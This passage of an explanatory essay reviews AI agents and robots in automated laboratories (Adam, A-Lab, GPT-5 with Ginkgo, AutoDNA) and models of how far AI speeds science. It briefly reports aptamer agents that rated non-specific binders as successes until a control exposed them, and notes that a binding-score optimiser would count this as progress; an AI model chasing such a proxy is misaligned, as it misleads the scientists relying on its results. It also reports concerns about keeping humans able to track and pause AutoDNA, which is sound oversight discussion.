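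In a third test, the agents had to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures using only a camera and a limited supply of tips. Over four rounds, one agent's error grew from 247 to 307 on the researchers' scale, where zero is perfect, because it added concentrated dye that overloaded the camera. It worked out the cause from its inconsistent data and wrote down what to avoid. An agent that inherited these notes reached an error of 58 on the next set of mixtures. It is hard to tell how much the notes helped, because another agent had reached an error of 85 on an earlier set without any. Agents limited to one round did slightly worse after inheriting notes, with their error rising from 142 to 162. Being able to respond to results during the task may have mattered more than the notes.

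All three tests used food colouring and water. Google tried the cycle on biological molecules in a companion project, presented alongside VERID in Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* in October 2026. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that fold and bind to a protein. The agents had three rounds of about 1,000 candidates each. Testing each round took one to two weeks and cost $1 to $3 per candidate.

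For myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, the agents found a folded shape that bound strongly and concentrated on it. 张 reports that the system at one point rated some molecules as better, until a control showed that they also bound to other things and did not really recognise the target. Specificity, a measure of how selectively the molecules bind myoglobin, had fallen from 75.0% to 19.1%. After the agents changed their design rules, it rose to 72.4%.

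An optimiser set to maximise binding strength would have counted the false success as progress and produced more designs like it. It therefore matters who thought of the control, which 张's report doesn't make clear. If an agent asked for it, the agent was doing a scientist's work rather than responding well to a safeguard that people had built into the test. People at Google still review the sequences, check the procedures and supervise the robot.

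Even a sound control covers only the error it was designed for. The company Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 pipetted drops to improve its model of pipetting precision and found that evaporation at the plate edges had caused about a third of the variation. According to the blog essay, the team knew about evaporation but was surprised by how much it mattered.

### Fixed machines, arms and general-purpose robots

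Laboratory machines are best at dispensing drops of liquid. Mahajan (2026), in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, divides the machines into boxes and arms. A liquid handler, which is a box, can move measured amounts between hundreds of wells thousands of times, but somebody has to program it for each task. Mahajan, who had never worked in such a laboratory but interviewed people who had, concludes that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating. If a student will do a procedure four times and then change it, programming the machine may take longer than doing the work by hand.

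Boxes therefore make the most sense where the work repeats. Language models could extend their use to less repetitive work by making them faster to program. Carnegie Mellon's drivers and the software that coordinates them took about eight hours to write, compared with several weeks for a typical installation by a vendor. But a box can't handle samples outside its casing. When a camera at Tetsuwan detected bubbles in a tube, the system found a centrifuge that could remove them, but a person had to carry the sample there and back, according to the blog essay.

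A robot arm can do some of that carrying, and it can use equipment built for people. In most automated laboratories, Zhuang and colleagues write, the arm is bolted down or runs on a rail, so it works only if the room's layout stays the same. Mobile robots can travel between instruments. R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* quotes the head of the robotics company Medra as saying that its systems can operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists already use. Medra sells the robots, and its figure doesn't measure whether they can operate those instruments reliably for months.

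An arm that works in an ordinary room also has to judge whether each step can begin and whether it has finished. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model made these judgments from images of a laboratory bench. It was right in 73.3% of 75 cases, and in about 82.7% when it could look up reference material. Most of the models tested found it harder to tell whether a step could begin than whether it was complete. At 82.7% accuracy, and if the errors were independent, the model would get all ten decisions right in a ten-decision procedure only about 15% of the time. Some of the errors would be harmless false alarms, but frequent unnecessary stops would make the arm of little use for overnight work.

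General-purpose robots, including humanoids, would in principle need no special equipment, because people designed laboratories for human bodies. One machine could pipette, change a sealing ring and fetch a reagent from the freezer. They would help most with the irregular jobs that people still do, but they are the furthest from being ready. In tests by Anthropic, general-purpose language models could not control a humanoid robot unless it already had a trained program for moving. On a good run, a model with no robotics training could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze, or take a plate off a counter and put it on a stove, but a laboratory would need it to succeed nearly every time. Newer models did much better than older ones, so this may change quickly.

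### Do instruments amount to a body?

Xu, Wang and colleagues define embodiment broadly enough to include an automated laboratory that only follows a script. Zhuang and colleagues distinguish embodiment from laboratory automation by requiring a system to turn its plans into physical actions, observe what happened and adapt its later decisions. They say autonomous discovery also requires the system to repeat the whole cycle from hypothesis to revision over long periods with little human help.

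In the laser pilot, whether the system counts as embodied depends on the definition. While Claude was developing the recovery program, it acted on the laser, saw the effect and changed its plan, which fits Zhuang and colleagues' description of embodiment. The finished program uses the same laser, sensors and controls. It is embodied in Xu and colleagues' sense because it reads instruments and moves controls, but it no longer learns.

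An enactivist would probably accept part of this, since Claude's adjustments to the laser changed its readings much as the walking kitten's steps changed what it saw. But the enactivist would add that Claude had nothing at stake, whereas QuEra loses money if the laser stays off its frequency. On this view, a laboratory full of instruments is still a tool of the living people who run it.

That reply addresses only the understanding argument, and it gives no reason to expect that the laser will stay unlocked or that the aptamers will fail to bind. The skill argument depends on more practical details, such as whether a camera can detect the bubbles and whether the agent will stop stirring.

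## What have automated laboratories found, and what did people still do?

Successful automated laboratories usually find a better recipe for something people already knew how to make. Occasionally they find a new fact about nature, which is harder to establish because somebody has to rule out other explanations and check that nobody had found it before. The published record starts in 2009, so it also shows how much of the work people have handed over to machines since then.

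### Adam and Eve

Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes but not which genes code for them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for these genes. For each enzyme, the software found the gene that codes for it in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar ones, and treated each match as a hypothesis. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients would change the growth of a strain that lacked the gene. The robots grew that strain and normal yeast, with and without those nutrients. Adam could start up to 1,000 such experiments a day, each typically lasting four days.

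Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12. People then confirmed three of the 12 by conventional experiments and found that published work already supported six more. Adam also reached at least one wrong conclusion. One strain's growth fitted the hypothesis that its missing gene makes the enzyme glutaminase. But that gene makes part of a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, and losing it could have caused the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include kinases, so the software could not generate this explanation.

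A fuller model might have avoided the mistake, but Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* that Adam worked partly because its theory was so narrow. That theory left out many known facts about yeast, so the robots could test every hypothesis it produced.

King's next robot, Eve, screened chemicals as possible drugs, using earlier results to choose which compounds to test next. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, report that Eve found that TNP-470, an anti-cancer compound, strongly blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite. Chemists already knew of the compound but not of this effect, and the finding is a long way from a treatment.

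### A better mixture and some disputed crystals

In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days, moving around an ordinary laboratory and using its instruments. The aim was to find mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water. The chemists chose ten ingredients, which allowed about 98 million combinations, and a Bayesian optimisation algorithm selected which to try. The best mixture was six times as active as the one the robot started with.

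The robot tried fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible mixtures, so there may well be better ones. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (2025), a review, describes a system that improved a test of enzyme activity after trying 7% of the possible combinations, but that system had far fewer to choose from. The optimiser in Liverpool contained no chemical theory, so the chemists had to explain why the mixture worked.

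The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, bakes mixed powders and uses X-rays to identify what has formed. Gerbrand Ceder's team reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Their main objection was that the calculations behind the target list assumed each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but similar atoms often trade places in a hot furnace. The product may be a disordered compound that chemists already know, with an X-ray pattern so close to the predicted one that automatic analysis identifies it as the target. Juelsholt's later reanalysis of the MatterGen compound found much the same problem.

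Ceder's team replied that they wanted to show what a laboratory could achieve with automatic analysis alone, and conceded that a person could interpret the X-ray patterns better. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, and the total is now 36 compounds from 57 targets. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can make many of the compounds they aim for, but not that they can recognise a new one.

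Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the laboratory's robots sometimes need human help at night. Work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

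### GPT-5 and a cheaper protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the liquid that contains the protein-making machinery (the lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, building blocks and an energy source. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks asked GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, to make the process cheaper. Smith, Wong and colleagues (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*) chose a test protein that glows green so that an instrument could measure how much was made.

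GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A program checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed and incubated the reactions, and software sent the measurements back to GPT-5 for the next round. People made many changes between rounds.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people supplied or changed |
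|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results; staff reformulated some stock solutions during the round |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | The results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA, better lysate, the best published recipe, internet access, data-analysis tools and more detailed measurements |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as round 4 |
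| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A marking scheme, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

These rounds used 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the whole project.

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also made 27% more protein per litre. The earlier recipe came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal", according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

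It is harder to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. A litre of Jewett's mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one cost about $1,280. Cheaper ingredients account for only about $65 of the difference, and nearly all the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 probably did not choose those amounts, because Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same amounts into every well, but it did have to find mixtures that worked well with less. The higher yield accounts for roughly half of the saving per gram. Yield rose and cost fell sharply in round 4, but people had changed so much at once that nobody can separate the effect of GPT-5's reasoning from the effects of better lysate and Jewett's recipe.

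The clearest evidence that GPT-5 contributed came earlier. Protein synthesis needs nucleotides, and the usual energy-rich form is expensive. Before seeing Jewett's paper, GPT-5 suggested cheaper precursors, including ribose and nucleotides with a single phosphate group, which had been essential to Jewett's savings on ingredients. It had worked out from its training alone a good part of what a specialist laboratory had found by experiment.

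People did the tests behind the $422 figure by hand, in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates. In the plates, the same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein. Another of GPT-5's mixtures cost $430 a gram in tubes and did much better in plates, where it made nearly three times as much protein as Jewett's recipe, though its yield varied widely. The comparison with Jewett's figures is also indirect, because his own laboratory measured them.

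Smith and colleagues write that human involvement in the experiments was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their list of who did what shows how much work this was. (Some people did more than one job.)

| Work | People named |
|---|---|
| Writing the robots' procedures | 2 |
| Writing the program that checked designs, and the link to the laboratory | 4 |
| Running GPT-5 and analysing its designs | 2 |
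| Building the DNA template | 7 |
| Preparing lysate | 8 |
| Purifying protein for calibration | 2 |
| Mixing stock solutions | 5 |
| Loading and unloading the robots, and experiments by hand | 8 |
| Software support during the runs | 5 |
| Monitoring the laboratory remotely | 6 |
| Scientific and technical advice on the biochemistry | 4 |

An outside company also produced the DNA in bulk. Staff bought the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, except those that nobody sold, which included most of the enzymes. GPT-5's notes from the first round reported that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. In response, staff diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and replaced or adjusted others that were forming solids. They tested these changes by hand. The median spread fell to 17%.

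Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental design flaw. In one, GPT-5 had tried to change the fixed amount of buffer, so the wells held too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, so the plate made no protein. This failure rate covers only designs that had passed the checking program. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would not pass.

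The result may not carry over well to other proteins. The team tried one of the new mixtures on 12 others. Six showed up on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI says the laboratory work still needed experienced operators.

### Yeast experiments with a language model

King's group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has since added language models to Eve. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, began with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which missing genes make the cells sensitive to which chemicals. One program searched the facts for patterns, and a statistical model linked the patterns to the levels of amino acids in the cells. Together they produced 1,933 hypotheses, including that yeast with less arginine, an amino acid, resists caffeine better.

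GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then turned selected hypotheses into experiments. To test the caffeine hypothesis, the robots grew yeast with caffeine, with extra arginine, with both and with neither, and used a different amino acid as a control. They measured growth for 20 hours and then analysed the chemicals inside the cells. Caffeine alone cut growth by about half. With both present, each added millimole of arginine per litre cut growth by a further 19% beyond their separate effects, as the hypothesis implied.

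The group tested nine hypotheses, and growth changed in the predicted direction for three. One of the other six was that extra glutamate would change how well yeast withstands formic acid. The effect was the opposite of the one predicted, and the control amino acid had a much larger effect. The software used the data from that experiment to rank other compounds, and chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid, which Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown before.

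This finding is new, but small and uncertain. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, so the second poison may have done less harm only because the first had already stopped most of the growth. The amount of aminoadipate inside the cells also fell, although the hypothesis required it to rise, so the explanation was probably wrong even though the prediction about growth was right.

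Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system is "not fully automated". People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried files between unconnected computers, and reviewed every experimental plan for safety. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King adds that people are still essential for setting research priorities and judging what a result means.

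### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lets a user request a molecular biology experiment in ordinary language. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), experts usually set up the instruments, procedure and optimisation rules in automated laboratories before AI takes over part of the work. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper that *Nature* published in November 2026, describes how AutoDNA's agents do more of this setup themselves. One agent reads the instrument manuals, represents each machine as a few simple commands with descriptions, much like the Model Hardware Standard, and writes the code that uses them. Others search the literature, plan the experiment and propose changes when a result is poor.

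In a test for a genetic sequence, the agent that wrote the code added a step the plan had left out, closing the tubes before heating them. If the tubes stay open, part of the sample evaporates. So a model can supply at least some of the steps that written plans omit because people take them for granted.

The main optimisation task was to make DNA with an enzyme that adds one letter at a time. The agents compared two washing solutions, added a detergent, and raised the amounts of the enzyme, a cobalt salt and the DNA letters. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell, so they stopped. The average yield was 97.8% per step in the *Nature* version, about the same as specialists had reached. Because the losses multiply, only about 11% of strands would be complete after 100 letters at that rate (0.978¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11).

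AutoDNA had an open-ended set of options because nobody gave it a list of variables, whereas the Liverpool robot chose among ten fixed ingredients. This is an advance in method, but the result only matched existing work. Similarly, in a cancer test, AutoDNA found a mutation in a patient's sample, but the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that clinical testing had already found it.

The longest demonstration stored a 46-character sentence in DNA and read it back exactly. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that AutoDNA took 203.5 hours and 11,382 operations to do this, on a platform with more than 20 kinds of instrument. The demonstration is a good test of whether a laboratory can keep running for eight days, though it is a very slow way to store a sentence.

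During those eight days, people cleared waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. Citing the published paper, Turner (2026) adds in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

### Better recipes and new facts

Optimisation also works well in enzyme engineering. CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, describes a system that needs only an enzyme's sequence and a way to score it. In four weeks, it made one enzyme 16 times as active and another 26 times as active, testing fewer than 500 versions of each.

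| System | What it could choose from | Kind of result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | Candidate genes for 13 enzymes | New facts, with at least one error | Supplied strains and materials, checked some results by hand |
| Liverpool robot, 2020 | About 98 million mixtures | Better recipe | Chose the ingredients, explained the result |
| A-Lab, 2023 | 58 target compounds | Compounds made, but their novelty disputed | Chose the direction of research, repaired faults, reinterpreted the X-ray data |
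| CABBI's system, 2025 | Variants of two enzymes | Better enzymes | Supplied the sequences and the score |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, 2026 | Mixtures of more than 20 ingredients | Better recipe | Prepared materials, wrote the robots' procedures, ran the final tests |
| Chalmers system, 2026 | 1,933 hypotheses | Small new facts | Prepared solutions, moved plates and files, reviewed safety |
| AutoDNA, 2026 | Variables the agents picked | Matched a known result | Refilled supplies, cleared waste, repaired faults, interpreted some results |

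The better recipes are easy to believe, because anyone can repeat the measurement. Each of the new facts raised a problem of interpretation: the kinase that Adam's model left out, the disorder in the A-Lab's crystals, the two poisons at Chalmers. More dexterous robots would not have solved any of these. The A-Lab's critics worked from the published data, without handling a sample. The software lacked knowledge of other explanations, which a better-informed model could have, and sometimes a further experiment was needed to choose between them.

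### How much human work is left?

Sparkes and colleagues wrote in 2010 that Adam should need people only to supply yeast strains and consumables. Sixteen years later, AutoDNA nearly fits that description. People still fill, empty and repair the machines. The intellectual work has changed much more than the physical work. Adam's designers gave it a model of yeast and a fixed form of hypothesis, whereas AutoDNA's agents write their own procedures and choose what to vary.

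This pattern gives some support to the skill argument, but most of the remaining jobs don't require unusual manual skill. Clearing waste is easy for a person, and people carry plates between machines because of how the lab is laid out. Brunnsåker and colleagues think custom robots or a better floor plan could remove their plate transfers. People probably still do such jobs because they are irregular and a machine for each would cost more than a technician's time. Repair is different because faults can be unforeseen, like the oxygen leak in Google's furnace.

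Whether a laboratory is called "autonomous" also depends on which human tasks the researchers count. The early version of the AutoDNA paper listed refilling reagents as the only manual intervention in the storage run. The published version also mentions clearing waste and the equipment failures that Turner notes. Papers usually list the human tasks but not the hours they took, so readers can't tell whether people spent ten minutes a day on a laboratory or ten hours. Hours of human work per confirmed result would be a better measure, if laboratories reported it.

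Set-up time is easy to overlook for the same reason. Adam's hardware was running by the end of 2005, and its discoveries were published in 2009. The team had worked out how to make the DNA before AutoDNA's eight-day run, and the agents retrieved the procedure from storage. In a commentary reported by 新浪网, James Zou of Stanford warns that without a common standard for connecting instruments, each new laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

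Published demonstrations also leave out most of what went wrong. One of the OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that both teams were somewhat surprised when the first experiments made any protein. A group whose robots never worked reliably would have had little to publish, so the success rates in these papers come from laboratories that got far enough to report, after their builders had fixed many of the faults.

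Some human work remains by choice. The Chalmers group could automate its safety reviews, but it describes this as an unsettled area of research. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who thinks AutoDNA makes it too hard for people to keep track of what it is doing. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, answers that it would need steps at which a person must authorise an experiment, and a way to pause one in progress. If laboratories adopt such measures, people could become more involved even as the machines need less help.

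## How much faster does laboratory science go if only the thinking is automated?

In most automated laboratories, AI has taken over more of the planning than of the physical work. Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when one part of a job speeds up and the rest does not. It is called Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings smaller and smaller gains. If a share *p* of the work goes *k* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

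*1/((1 − p) + p/k)*

In a twelve-month project, scientists might spend four months at their desks, reading, planning and analysing, and eight months at the bench or waiting for results, so *p* is one third. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the project goes 1.43 times as fast. If the desk work becomes instant, the project goes 1.5 times as fast and still takes eight months.

Automating a step that takes up little of the total time speeds up the whole process very little. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes a letter to investors in which Anthropic's founders say their AI can cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. If the report took three months of that, writing it instantly would make the whole process about 3% faster.

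Thinking and lab work overlap in real projects. Scientists often write up one experiment while the next one runs, so automating some of their desk work saves no time. But some bench time is spent looking for an explanation. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose London laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. An AI might have suggested the gasket sooner, but someone would still have had to notice the chemical's oily film or test for it.

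### Fewer experiments, and several at once

Thinking can also reduce the amount of bench work. Suppose the eight bench months consist of eight month-long experiments run one after another.

| Change to the project | Desk | Bench | Total | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 8 months | 8 months | 1.5 |
| Half as many experiments, thinking at the old speed | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 1.5 |
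| Instant thinking and half as many experiments | 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 3 |
| The same, with the four experiments in two rounds of two | 0 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 |
| The same, with all four at once | 0 | 1 month | 1 month | 12 |

In this example, choosing experiments well enough to need only half of them saves as much time as making all the thinking instant. But the scientists can run all four at once only if they don't need the result of one to design another.

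*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes Genesis, a robotic system for studying yeast that succeeds Adam and Eve, and gives its target as 1,000 tiny bioreactors running a total of 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, or one per reactor. At that rate, Genesis could test 1,000 separate ideas in a day, but a line of research with 30 steps, each depending on the one before, would still take a month.

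Better choices of what to test don't always save time. At the success rate of Claude's best set-up for designing protein binders, a laboratory needs to test about three designs to get one binder, compared with about eight at the field's typical rate. But laboratories test such designs at the same time, so testing fewer mostly saves money.

Choosing experiments becomes more important as AI makes ideas easier to generate. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) observes that language models propose more experiments than a laboratory can run. The hard part is then picking the informative ones, recognising when a question is settled, and stopping when none of the available explanations is right. An AI that kept running experiments to choose among wrong explanations would waste bench time faster than a person could.

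### Delays that robots can and cannot shorten

The month each experiment takes could be shortened, because part of it may be spent waiting for a machine to be free or for people to return to work.

| Cause of the delay | Example | Duration | Would money or robots shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person or a free machine between steps | Cloning DNA and putting it into cells | Up to a week, in steps of several hours to a day | Partly |
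| Set-up | Connecting a laboratory's instruments | Several weeks for a typical vendor | Yes; Carnegie Mellon's team wrote its software in about eight hours |
| Nights and weekends | A laboratory staffed 40 hours a week | 128 idle hours a week | Yes |
| Cell growth | Human cells dividing | About a day per division | No |
| Following patients | Trials of osteoporosis drugs | Three to five years | Very little |
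| Ageing | Showing that a drug delays death | Decades | No |

If queues, set-up and idle nights took up half of each month in the twelve-month project, robots that removed them would cut two rounds of experiments from two months to one. The other month would remain, because a robot cannot make cells divide faster. Growing a single cell into a billion takes about 30 divisions, which is 10 hours for *E. coli*, dividing about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and a month for human cells.

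Better ideas can sometimes shorten delays that money and robots cannot. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy genes without organisms. Cell-free protein synthesis, which GPT-5 made cheaper, already avoids growing a new batch of cells for every protein. But a faster-growing organism can't shorten a five-year study of a drug's effects on people.

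Only the first three delays in the table are related to lacking a body. A human scientist waits just as long for cells to grow or patients to age.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecasts what AI could do for biology. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The model has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run.

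Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. More intelligence doesn't help when something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, the need for human permission and cooperation, and physical law. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them.

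He still expects high returns to intelligence in biology. In his view, the field makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, and together these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, because the same few researchers tend to make them, many came years later than they could have, and many don't depend on one another. This would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

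CRISPR fits the argument only in part. Researchers reported its odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987, and biologists turned the system into an editing tool in 2012. In 2005 several groups compared sequences in databases and found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. A good enough reader could have found this once the viral sequences were available. But it took experiments on bacteria to show that the system defends against viruses, and more experiments to learn how to aim its enzyme. The fact that a few researchers make many discoveries also supports the argument only in part. It may reflect their talent, but successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories.

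The limits Amodei describes depend on how many years are available as well as on speed. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both would mean going at least 100 times as fast as now. The difference is that experiments and new equipment take some minimum time and need some minimum number of rounds, and ten years leaves room for many more rounds than one. If a round takes two weeks, like the slower rounds in Google's aptamer project, a year has room for 26, however many experiments run in each.

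He has kept to the forecast since. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said clinical trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and worried that AI would find drugs faster than regulators could process them. In August, he wrote that the best way to persuade sceptics would be for AI companies to cure cancer, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*). In a November video for prospective Anthropic shareholders, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in probably less than a decade. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible.

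The date is consistent with Amodei's essay, which gave a range of seven to twelve years from 2024 if powerful AI came soon, but the promise is bigger. In the essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He also noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year. A century of decline at that rate would leave about 13% of today's death rate (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and the 95% reduction he considers possible would take nearly 150 years. His cancer forecast therefore requires AI to do more than fit a century of the current trend into ten years.

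박 reports that Anthropic has also begun drug discovery and opened its own laboratory in San Francisco, which fits its view that intelligence needs experiments to work on.

### Do better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes huge studies to detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in about nine months.

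Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. (She says he predicted that trials will take a year, but in the transcript Patel supposes this.) Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work. About 84% of large final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two new drugs remain in late-stage development.

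The quality of a drug affects how long its trial must last. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone within three years, and the researchers want the usual 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

| Drug | People needed, half of them untreated | Time to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents half of the fractures | About 4,600 | 3 years |
| Prevents 90% of the fractures | About 1,050 | 3 years |
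| Prevents 90% of the fractures | About 4,600 | About 8 months |

A much better drug could therefore have a much shorter or smaller trial. Teslo grants that researchers can stop a trial early when a benefit is overwhelming. Real trials are harder than the one in this calculation, because doctors usually have to compare a new drug with an existing one. Eight months of data also can't reveal a side effect that appears in the fourth year, or show that the benefit lasts. Even an excellent drug against ageing might take decades to show its effect. Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it yet.

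A trial can sometimes measure a substitute that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo writes that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately and the approval process was long and unclear. Giving AI a body or more intelligence would not have directly removed those obstacles. She recommends reforms such as adopting Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and the regulator is only notified.

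### Weak links

Economists make a more general version of the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. If every task but one became infinitely productive, output would still be limited by the last one, which they call a weak link. How tightly depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, a number saying how easily one input can replace another. Suppose each task *i* starts with a share *s* of the total and becomes *A* times as productive. In a simplified form of their model, output then grows by a factor of

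*(Σ sᵢAᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

When *σ* is 0.5, this is Amdahl's law, and making a third of the work infinitely fast, as in the twelve-month project, gives a speedup of 1.5. When *σ* is 0.25, the tasks can hardly substitute for each other, and the speedup is only 1.14. When *σ* is 0.8, extra thinking can replace a good deal of bench work, and the speedup is about 5. When *σ* is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit. Amodei's optimism about biology amounts to a belief that *σ* is fairly high, or that it rises as AI invents better tools.

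Jones and Tonetti assume that *σ* is well below 1 for the economy as a whole. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with existing machines still improving. This suggests that once AI plans quickly, a laboratory gains more from automating the next slow step than from speeding up planning further.

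Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower change than Amodei does. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. The paper is marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

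Some weak links have also become stronger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI systems now propose hypotheses, and a few have chosen which ones to test. In laboratory science, that moves the weak link towards the experiment.

### Slow and noisy answers

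In an August 2026 review, Zitnik and her colleagues describe feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. Mathematicians have improved bounds on problems open for decades by having AI generate and check huge numbers of candidates, but biologists can't do this when each test takes weeks and may give an inconclusive or misleading result.

Noise increases the number of tests needed. The minimum of about 110 yes-or-no tests to find one drug-like molecule assumes that every answer is right. If each test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, it provides only about 28% as much information as a perfect test, so the minimum rises to about 400. Run one after another, 400 tests take less than seven minutes at one second each, but nearly eight years at one week each.

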